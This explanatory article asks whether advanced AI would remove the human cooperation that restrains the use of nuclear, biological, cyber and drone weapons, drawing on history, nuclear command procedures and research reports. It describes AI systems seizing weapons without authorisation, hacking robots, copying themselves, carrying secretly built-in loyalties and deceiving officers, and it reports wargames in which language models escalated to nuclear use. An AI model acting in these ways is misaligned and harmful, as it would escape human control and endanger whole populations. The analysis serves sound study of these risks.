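# Superintelligent AI and Human Control over Dangerous Weapons

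## How people control dangerous weapons today

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from research and engineering to planning and persuasion. People who study its risks ask how it would affect the control of dangerous weapons. Until now, every such weapon has needed people to build, maintain and guard it, choose its target and give the order to use it. Any of those people could refuse, stall, warn somebody or do the job badly. Some writers argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the need for these people. Judging that argument requires knowing how people control weapons now, and "control" covers several quite different arrangements.

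Five kinds of weapon matter here. Nuclear weapons get their force from splitting or fusing atoms. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or the toxins they make, and chemical weapons, such as nerve agents, poison their victims directly. Cyber weapons are programs that break into computers and damage them or the machinery they run, such as a power grid. The last kind is conventional weapons (guns, bombs, missiles, armed drones) used in numbers large enough to kill or subdue a population. Armed drones belong on this list when many thousands are used together. The journalist David Kirichenko notes that drones now cause almost 70% of all casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war.

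### What people do in a weapon's life

A weapon has *human dependence* when nobody can make it, keep it working, authorise it or use it without the cooperation of particular people. The word "particular" matters. A general who wants to fire a missile needs the technician who understands it and the officer who holds the key, and a crowd of willing strangers will not do instead. A *human role* is one job on which the weapon depends. The main roles, in rough order from the factory to the strike, are these:

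- Producing. A biological weapon needs someone who can grow a pathogen, keep it alive and infectious, and turn it into a form that spreads.
- Repairing. Many nuclear warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion. Half of it decays about every twelve years, so technicians have to keep replacing it.
- Guarding. Soldiers watch over a bunker of chemical shells and decide who gets in.
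- Targeting. Before a conventional air strike, an analyst works out which building to hit and who is likely to be inside.
- Authorising. Someone with the standing to do so gives the order. For American nuclear weapons that person is the president.
- Launching. In a cyber attack, an operator picks the moment and sends the malicious program into the target's network.

Each role matters much more for some weapons than for others. A nuclear arsenal needs many people at every stage. The United States divides its land-based missiles among three missile wings in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, and it staffs command posts on the ground and aboard special aircraft so that the president's order can reach the crews. A contagious pathogen requires skilled people until its release but nobody afterwards, because it spreads by infection. A cyber weapon can be copied at almost no cost, and it needs experts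 mainly to write it and to update it whenever the target's owner fixes the flaw it exploited.

In 1950, General Curtis LeMay commanded Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, but he depended on another general, Robert Miller Montague, for the bombs, which were kept under Montague's command at Sandia Base in New Mexico. On 27 June, two days after the Korean War began, LeMay secretly agreed with Montague that Strategic Air Command would take the bombs if a nuclear attack came and it lost contact with both the president and the air force's alternate headquarters. LeMay later doubted that he would have retaliated for the loss of Washington alone, though he would certainly not have waited for an enemy to destroy half the country.

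Separating bombers from bombs gave a second person a say, because LeMay could do nothing without Montague. But Montague secretly agreed, and from then on the arrangement protected the president's authority less than it appeared to. A human role works as a check only if the person who fills it is willing to refuse. Refusal can also do harm, since a technician who can stall an unlawful attack can stall a lawful defence too.

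### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in the use of force in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding what to do about it and striking. Bonnie Docherty set out three degrees of human control in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, and her terms for them are still used.

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each use of force. A drone pilot who watches a video feed and presses the trigger is in the loop. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can fire without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx work this way. The radar detects an incoming missile, the gun engages it using criteria the crew set beforehand, and the crew can switch the gun off. Navies have accepted such guns since the 1970s because missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each burst.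 With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the use of force or can interrupt it. This was true of land mines long before AI existed.

Governments have argued for years about which of these weapons to call "autonomous". In September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts settled on describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target with force, without intervention by its human operator. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses a broader definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

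The loop terms apply only to the last moments of a weapon's use. A drone that hunts for targets by itself, with no radio link, has no human in or on the loop, yet it may still depend heavily on people, who built it, charged its batteries, loaded its explosive and carried it to the front. The term "out of the loop" therefore does not cover most of the human roles listed above.

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee human control. Control is *nominal* when a human formally approves an action but lacks the time, information or power to change it.

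Time is the easiest of these to measure. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System sifts battlefield data and, during the 2026 war with Iran, included a version of the chatbot Grok. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That averages one target in just under three minutes. A single officer who had to approve every strike at that pace could have done little to check each one. But many officers can share such work, and some of them may have studied their targets for weeks before the war, so the figure does not prove that anyone's control was nominal.

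Lack of information is harder to see from outside. Maven is a decision-support system, a type of software that collects and analyses data and recommends actions, while people and other weapons apply the force. An officer using such a system may see a name, a building and perhaps a score, but not the phone records and hours of footage from which the software derived them. The officer needs a reason to reject the recommendation, and any reason is probably in the data he or she has not seen. Operators can also lack power even when they have plenty of time and information. An operator may know that a strike is a mistake and have an hour to spare, but cannot prevent it if refusing merely passes the decision to a colleague who will approve it.

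Diplomats and campaigners call for "meaningful human control" over weapons. They ask that people know enough about the weapon and the situation, can exercise the judgement that the laws of war demand, and can limit the weapon's tasks and targets. These conditions are sensible but hard for an outsider to check. If an officer approves every recommendation a system makes for a month, an outsider can't tell from the log whether she approved them without scrutiny or reviewed each one carefully and found it sound.

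### Three meanings of "human control"

Officials, campaigners and researchers all call for "human control" of weapons, and they do not all want the same thing.

Some commitments to human control require only that *a human decide*, rather than a machine, whether to use the weapon. One person is enough, so a dictator who could fire an entire arsenal without anyone's help would meet this requirement. Public promises about nuclear weapons tend to take this form. President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in February 2026 a senior US defence official told *The Washington Post* that a human remains in the loop on every decision whether to use them.

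Others want *many humans to have to cooperate*. Whoever gives the order needs crews, mechanics, guards and signallers to carry it out, and if enough of them refuse, they can block it. President Barack Obama came close to this idea in October 2016, when he recalled worrying early on that a president could use drones to wage endless wars around the world, many of them secret, without accountability or democratic debate. In the future he feared, a human would still decide on every war but would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

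Human control can also mean that *a human can stop the weapon* once it is in use, by recalling it, switching it off or disarming it. The crew of a Phalanx gun can do this, but the people who lay a minefield would have to go back and dig it up. The UN experts' text of September 2026 leaves open whether control requires this ability. The experts agreed that autonomous weapons require human control and judgement, but they also accepted that people may exercise control indirectly, through measures they take before the weapon is used, during its use, or both. A government could argue that it meets this standard by limiting the area and hours in which a weapon may search for targets, even if nobody can recall it.

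An American land-based nuclear missile is one of the most closely guarded weapons in the world, and only the president can order its use. Launching it requires many people to cooperate. Procedures and code locks prevent any single officer from launching it alone, and launch crews depend on the people who maintain the missile and carry the order. After launch, no one can stop the missile during the half-hour or so before it lands, because missiles on duty carry no device for recalling them or destroying them in flight.

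Because these three meanings of control are separate, a change in technology can strengthen one and weaken another. If machines took over the work of the launch crews and mechanics, the president would decide as before, but far fewer people would have to agree. A better radio link might let an operator call off a drone in flight, which a gunner cannot do with a shell. Anyone who says that humans will "remain in control" of a weapon should therefore say who decides, how many others have to agree, and whether anyone can call off an attack once it has begun.

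### How capable AI is now

At the end of November 2026, the strongest AI systems are far better than people at some kinds of intellectual work and worse at others. They have become superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). At METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the skills most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The systems do best where a computer can check the answer and lag where the work calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new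 tests of AI and its staff considered none of the results useful, although METR now rates the newest models as borderline at this task, up from clearly inadequate a year ago. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and added that humans are still central to the work. All of these results concern work at a computer, not physical tasks such as repairing a warhead or guarding a bunker. There is no agreement that any existing system is superintelligent, and OpenAI still describes superintelligence as a future development in *People must remain in control of the future*.

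## Stating the claim that AI would remove the need for human operators

The argument that AI would end human dependence is a prediction about systems more capable than today's, and its supporters often run several steps together. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous weapons need the cooperation of particular people.
2. Those people sometimes refuse an order, leak it or delay it.
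3. Their refusals, and leaders' fear of them, restrain the use of weapons.
4. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the same people's jobs.
5. The people who control weapons have reasons to let AI do those jobs, or else an AI system could use the weapons without anyone's permission.
6. So the restraint would weaken or vanish.

The first three premises are about the past and present, so historical evidence bears on them directly. Weapons do need people, though how many and at what stage varies. Many refusals are also on record. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, cites officials who would not carry out a president's order, corporate whistleblowers, and soldiers who declined to join coups. The usual nuclear example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to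 be false in 1983.

Premise 3 is harder to establish because it requires that refusals change what happens, not just that they occur. A leader who expects his officers to refuse may never give the order, so the historical record could understate how much refusal restrains leaders. The record could also overstate this effect, since leaders hold back for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation. And would-be rulers have often found enough willing soldiers. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. It is reasonable to believe that refusal restrains leaders somewhat, but nobody knows how much.

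Premise 4 requires more advanced AI for some roles than for others. Steering a drone or sorting satellite images takes only software that does one job well. Repairing a warhead takes dexterous robots as well as intelligence. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots need significant technical progress before they match people at every task. Inventing a new class of weapon, or breaking into a well-defended command network and staying there, may take superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can therefore still accept the argument for some roles.

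The two halves of premise 5 need different evidence. Whether armies want to automate depends on budgets, rivalries and doctrine, and much of the answer is already observable. Judging whether an AI system could use a weapon without permission requires comparing the system's abilities with the locks, guards and computer security around that weapon.

The argument also assumes, though its supporters do not always say so, that the AI would obey orders a person would have refused. Whether it would depends on politics and training at least as much as on how capable it becomes. A developer could train a system to reject unlawful orders, and Forethought expects pressure to do so, especially in armies and governments. But its report also describes a scenario in which military officials, amid rising tension with a rival, buy robots to replace soldiers, while the head of state presses for the robots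 to obey him. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

### Delegation

In *delegation*, a state or army deliberately gives human roles to AI. This requires no plot, and officials may have good reasons for each step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes militaries that cede authority through a series of small, sensible-looking decisions, each of which saves time or money. In this account, AI systems gain control without seizing it, and going back would endanger the country because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

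*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two more reasons why states would automate. First, AI systems can process information around the clock and may cost less than officials in the long run. Second, they may also give rulers greater control, because an AI system that its owners can control does not build its own power base, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. The second reason is most relevant to weapons, since a ruler may want AI for the same quality that removes the restraint in premise 3.

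Kulveit and colleagues then explain how relying on human soldiers and police restrains a government. It cannot mistreat its security forces too badly, or harm too many of the people from whom it recruits them, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. If machines did their work, both checks would weaken. Ordinary people would also have less leverage, since a state with advanced AI might predict a protest and shut it down before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue, which has less reason to listen to its citizens because it needs less from them.

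The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure it, and nobody has shown how much of the check any army has already lost. Delegating roles to AI also need not eliminate the check. An air force could automate every cockpit and still require a dozen officers to approve each mission. The danger depends on which roles it hands over and whether the remaining officers have real control.

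### Concentration

*Concentration* occurs when AI lets a few people use weapons that once needed the cooperation of many. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described this as his main fear about autonomous weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He imagined millions or billions of armed drones, each steered by powerful AI and coordinated by a still more powerful system. Such a force might defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He worried that with too few "fingers on the button", one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

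Amodei defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies of it. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He did not claim that the drone army existed, and noted that most of the weapons then in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. He did not want democracies to give up autonomous weapons, since they might need them to defend themselves. But he thought elected governments might turn the weapons on their own people, because so few people would need to agree to it.

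Amodei returned to the point twice in the following months. In March, amid Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, he warned that a single leader could command ten million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained people would be more likely to object to. This claim requires only that people refuse such orders more often than the machines would.

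Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the technology he warns about, and critics question his motives. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would hamper open models, which anyone can download and run. It also reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Donald Trump, has made a similar charge of fearmongering. Neither charge shows that the argument is wrong. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had already set out the mechanism in more detail in April 2025, so readers can test its steps without trusting Amodei.

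The coups report notes that even dictators rely on others, and gives three ways AI could change that. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company, most likely an executive, could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design.

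Forethought describes several ways AI could give someone armed force, each removing the need for different people. If an army's robots take orders from one man, he no longer needs soldiers. If plotters hack robots that the army already uses, they can bypass the whole chain of command. Plotters could also build a force in secret. At present, assembling a private army takes so many people and so much time that the authorities would notice, but automated laboratories and factories would have no employees to report it. Plotters would not need to control the entire military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him.

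Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that such a coup would require AI far more capable than today's, and that loyal or secretly loyal systems become dangerous only once governments and armies use them in important roles. Their scenarios show how a coup could happen but not how likely one is.

New weapons could also concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all military research and might produce a "superweapon". They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps by using a cyber weapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, for example by locating all their submarines or intercepting their missiles.

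This makes the staffing of existing weapons less reassuring. A missile force needs many people partly because engineers designed it decades ago around the workers they had, but a weapon designed by AI could need very few from the start. The superweapons argument is, however, the most speculative part of the case for concentration. Hendrycks and colleagues list candidate weapons without showing that anyone could build them, and they expect rivals to sabotage an AI project that threatened to give one state a monopoly.

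In every version of concentration, a human still decides whether to attack, so a promise that requires only this would not prevent it.

### Seizure

In *seizure*, an AI system gains the use of a weapon that no one authorised it to use. If a general uses AI to hack another unit's drones, that is concentration, because a person directs the attack. When the AI system takes the drones without human direction, the first two meanings of human control both fail, because no human decides and no group of humans has to cooperate. The third may also fail, if nobody can stop the system.

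Amodei answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that they could take over existing robots and vehicles, design new ones, or pay and manipulate people to act for them. He does not think AI will inevitably seek power, and he criticises people who treat that as proven. His own, less specific concern is that developers already see odd and deceptive behaviour they did not intend, and that similar behaviour could be catastrophic if a far more capable system pursued it persistently.

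Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which one person releases a capable AI agent without safeguards and tells it to survive and spread. It steals money, copies itself to scattered data centres and hacks humanoid robots, which it uses to make and release biological weapons. They call the sequence straightforward once the AI has the robots, but they say little about the hardest part, which is growing the pathogen and keeping it infectious. A person or a robot would have to do that work, and they describe today's robots as rudimentary. They also concede that ChaosGPT, an early agent whose maker instructed it to cause harm, achieved nothing.

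Seizing a closely guarded weapon probably requires more capable AI than the other routes do, because the system must overcome people who are trying to keep it out. Earlier delegation would reduce the capability required, since an AI system that already flies an army's drones needs only to stop following its instructions. A cautious government might therefore refuse to delegate a role that AI can perform well, to keep the system away from the weapon.

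AI could also remove the check that human operators provide without replacing any of them. Amodei mentions influence operations against the people who run nuclear weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers rely on, and it tells them all at once that a coup has broad support and is already complete. The officers could still refuse to cooperate, but they believe it is too late for refusal to matter. The claim that AI would remove the need for human operators is therefore too narrow, because operators might still be needed but no longer restrain anyone.

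### A worked example of refusal

A simple calculation shows why premise 3 matters. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders a missile strike on the city where his opponents are meeting, and *n* people must each do something before the missile can fly. If each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, they decide independently, and any refusal stops the strike, then the chance that it goes ahead is 0.95ⁿ. That is about 86 per cent for 3 people, 36 per cent for 20 and under 1 per cent for 100. An order that needs many people is therefore likely to fail even when each of them is very likely to obey.

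If the president replaces 97 of the 100 people with machines that never refuse, the chance of a strike rises from under 1 per cent to 86 per cent. Replacing the first 50 raises it only to about 8 per cent, so early automation can look harmless.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each person refuses only 1 per cent of the time, a hundred people will all carry out the order 37 per cent of the time. Three features of real organisations weaken the check further.

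People's decisions are not independent, because members of a unit share their training, hear the same briefing and watch one another. Suppose that half the time the briefing convinces everyone that the strike is lawful, so nobody refuses, and that otherwise each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 5 per cent, but even with a hundred people the strike now goes ahead slightly more than half the time, and adding more people cannot bring that below half.

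Leaders can replace people who refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. If the president in the example can replace each refuser once, with someone who also has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, a role blocks the strike only when both people refuse. With a hundred roles, the chance of a strike rises to 78 per cent. The refusals of 1973 still mattered because they caused an outcry that damaged Nixon, but an outcry after a missile strike could not save the city that was hit.

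Armed forces also build several paths to the same launch, so that an enemy cannot prevent the launch by destroying one. If the hundred people are divided into five crews of twenty, any of which can launch alone, a single refusal stops only one crew, and the chance that at least one crew launches is about 89 per cent.

A large staff is weak evidence of a strong human check on a weapon's use. A better measure is how many people could each prevent its use by refusing to do their part, and that number may be small even when thousands work on the weapon.

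Copies of one AI model tend to respond alike to the same order, so a hundred copies may provide little more of a check than one. If the model refuses an order to strike 5 per cent of the time and its copies always agree, the strike goes ahead 95 per cent of the time. If its developer has instead trained it to refuse 99 per cent of the time, and the president cannot retrain it, that one model would stop the strike more reliably than twenty people who each independently refuse 5 per cent of the time. Those twenty people would stop it 64 per cent of the time. Replacing people with AI therefore makes restraint depend on how a few systems were trained and who can change them, but does not necessarily weaken it.

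### The harm that people do

Human operators can refuse orders, but they also commit atrocities and make fatal mistakes. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Machines do not take revenge, get tired or become frightened. On this view, replacing human operators with machines would prevent a great deal of harm, though it would also remove the chance of refusal.

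Every extra person with access to a weapon is also someone who might steal or misuse it. If each of a hundred people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. A weapon that a single insider could release might well be safer with a smaller staff.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that ideologies have driven people to murder and even genocide, but reply that the systems responsible still relied on people. This gave people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. AI could remove even this limit. Their reply is true as far as it goes, but such a collapse can come far too late. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days, and they had ample human cooperation.

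My Lai supports both sides. Most of the soldiers did not stop the killing. But Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who heard about the massacre from others, later wrote to Congress and the Pentagon, and his letters prompted an investigation. Lieutenant William Calley had ordered men to shoot. Machines that simply obeyed him would have done so, and would not have rescued anyone or reported the massacre.

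Replacing human operators with AI is most likely to prevent harm that nobody in command wants, such as harm from a misread radar screen or a panicked shot. It helps much less when the commander intends the harm, and may make that harm worse by removing the people who could have objected. An army could in principle automate radar monitoring and keep people in charge of the order to fire. Whether it would do so in a fast-moving war against a faster opponent depends on the pressures to delegate that order to AI.

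### Four questions to put to each weapon

The premises have to be judged separately for each weapon, because a role that is essential to one may not exist for another. A reader can do this by asking four questions, illustrated here with the Phalanx ship-defence gun.

1. *Which human roles does the weapon need?* The answer should cover its whole life, from production to use, and should say how many people could stop it by refusing. Phalanx needs sailors to load it, maintain it and switch it on.

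2. *Can AI fill those roles?* A laboratory demonstration is weaker evidence than use in the field, and physical work needs a separate answer from work at a computer. Phalanx has found and engaged missiles by itself for decades, without anything close to superintelligence, but it cannot reload or repair itself.

3. *Has anyone given AI those roles, or could it take them?* A capable system may have no access to the weapon, and a mediocre one may have a great deal. Navies deliberately gave Phalanx the job of engaging incoming missiles and kept the other jobs for their crews.

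4. *Could a human still stop the weapon?* Nominal control does not count. A Phalanx crew can switch the gun off, but if it fires at the wrong aircraft they may have only seconds to notice.

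## Checking nuclear weapons

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and most publish little about how they would launch one. The United States has published the most, so its arsenal is the easiest to study when asking which people a nuclear weapon depends on, whether AI could replace them, whether anyone has allowed that, and whether a person could still call off an attack.

### From warning to launch

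Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the chief executive. It rests largely on policy and tradition, although officials often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. In outline, a launch in response to an attack would go like this:

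1. *Warning.* Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground later pick up the missiles themselves. Officers who monitor these sensors judge whether the attack is real and report how confident they are.
2. *Conference.* The president joins an emergency call with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, who describe the attack and the options for responding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).
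3. *Decision.* The president chooses. Nobody on the call has a veto.
4. *Authentication.* As Gronlund (2018) describes, the president calls the Pentagon's command centre and reads out a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", and an officer checks it.
5. *Transmission.* The command centre sends an encrypted order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.
6. *Crew action.* The crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. Land-based missiles can leave within minutes and nobody can recall them. Bombers need hours to reach their targets, and commanders can call them back until they release their weapons.

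A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Detecting the missile, holding the call and transmitting the order take up much of that time, so the president might have ten minutes or fewer to decide. A president who wanted to strike first could do so without any warning of an incoming attack.

People are involved at every step, but few of them could prevent a launch by refusing. Advisers can argue or resign. An officer in the command centre could decline to send the order, but the president could turn to another command post. In 2017, General John Hyten, who then led the command in charge of American nuclear forces, said that his job was to give advice. He said he would tell a president if an order was illegal, and that he expected they would then look for a lawful option.

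The air force also chooses its launch officers partly for their willingness to obey. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for the job, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained why a refusal in the launch centres would achieve so little. Five crews of two officers share control of a squadron of up to 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch all of them, so three crews could refuse without preventing a launch. If each of the ten officers independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Even if each officer had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, it would launch more than a third of the time.

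Replacing all ten officers with machines would therefore remove much less restraint than one might expect from their number. The officers and advisers closest to the president probably matter more, because they can question an order before it reaches hundreds of people trained to carry it out.

Technicians influence the arsenal more slowly. If everyone who replaces tritium or repairs missiles walked out, the arsenal would decay over months and years, but most of it would still work that day, so relying on technicians doesn't protect against a sudden order to use it. AI cannot do their jobs without very capable robots, so the arsenal may depend on them long after software could run everything else.

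Gronlund proposes requiring two officials in the line of presidential succession to approve any nuclear attack. Either official could then block an attack. Adding launch crews, however many, would not provide that check.

### Pairs of people and coded locks

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the codes and controls that could launch one. Each member of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, the officers turn their keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

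A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, and modern versions disable it after several wrong attempts. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe. Two years earlier, members of Congress touring the bases had found a lone American sentry guarding allied aircraft that already carried American bombs. British submarine crews, by contrast, need no code from London to fire their missiles. The Royal Navy relies on the discipline of the several people aboard who must cooperate to launch them.

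Both safeguards make it harder for people without permission, such as a mutinous crew or a thief, to use the weapon. They strengthen human control in the sense that the right person decides, but they do not restrain a president, whose order releases the codes that crews need.

AI could weaken the two-person rule without anyone formally breaking it. The rule is valuable because two people may notice different things. If copies of one model replaced the two people who turn the launch keys, a launch would still require two separate actions, but a forged message that deceived one copy would very likely deceive the other.

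### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

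Petrov stopped a false warning from reaching his leaders as a confirmed attack, at a tense moment and with minutes to think. People often say that he prevented a nuclear war, but nobody can show this, because he had no missiles to launch and the leaders well above him, who would have made the decision, could also have asked what the radars had detected. He drew on knowledge that the satellite system lacked, about how a war would probably begin and how far to trust new equipment. Engineers could give a modern AI system some of that knowledge, but they could not train it on real nuclear missile attacks, since there have been none.

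While Petrov's bunker still relied on an officer's judgement, Soviet engineers were building Perimeter, a system that needed far fewer people. It went into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they found any and contact with the high command was lost, special rockets would take off and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

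Accounts differ on how automatic the Soviet Perimeter system was. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said that leaders first had to activate it in a crisis, and that a small crew in a deep bunker then decided whether to launch the rockets. Some other Soviet insiders described a trigger that needed no human action once the leaders had switched it on. Yarynich and others also recalled plans for a fully automatic version, known in popular accounts as the "Dead Hand", which they said the military rejected. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published how it works now.

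Even by Yarynich's account, a few duty officers using 1980s electronics could have launched much of an arsenal without approval from any surviving superior. Sending a launch order takes almost no intelligence, so it can be automated without superintelligence. People remain in the launch process because governments have wanted them there. Yarynich also thought that Perimeter encouraged restraint, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real. A government might find the same argument attractive for an AI system.

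### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove it wrong. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, and left aside whether it would want to.

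Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI system fired every warhead in the world, people live too far apart for the blasts to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. He expected such an attack to be catastrophic but to leave survivors.

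This has little bearing on who controls the weapons, since a war could kill billions of people without causing extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the RAND study also concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command and control. RAND added that this could change if governments integrated AI models into the decision chain, or if AI gained unauthorised access to the systems.

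The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* recounts that RAND's nuclear scenario also includes deception. AI could spread messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or feed them false technical data and signals. This possibility weakens the reassurance about safeguards, because the biscuit and the coded locks establish that an order came from the president but would not stop one given because of a fake radar track. Defence against deception depends on the quality of the warning and on the people who question it.

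The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, objected to RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI system would need to kill only enough people to make the rest submit, and could then do as it liked indefinitely. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. The group is right that RAND's test ignores coercion. But Germany had already invaded the Netherlands and had the troops to occupy it. An AI system that destroyed a city would still need some way to govern the survivors, so the example does not show that a few warheads would be enough.

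### Language models in simulated crises

RAND's first condition is AI in the decision chain. Researchers have studied how AI would behave there by having language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play a national leader in an invented crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early version of this kind of test on five language models, all now obsolete. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's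 use it."

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a subordinate acting without permission, and told only the affected model.

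Every game included nuclear threats or posturing. The models differed more in what they did next:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

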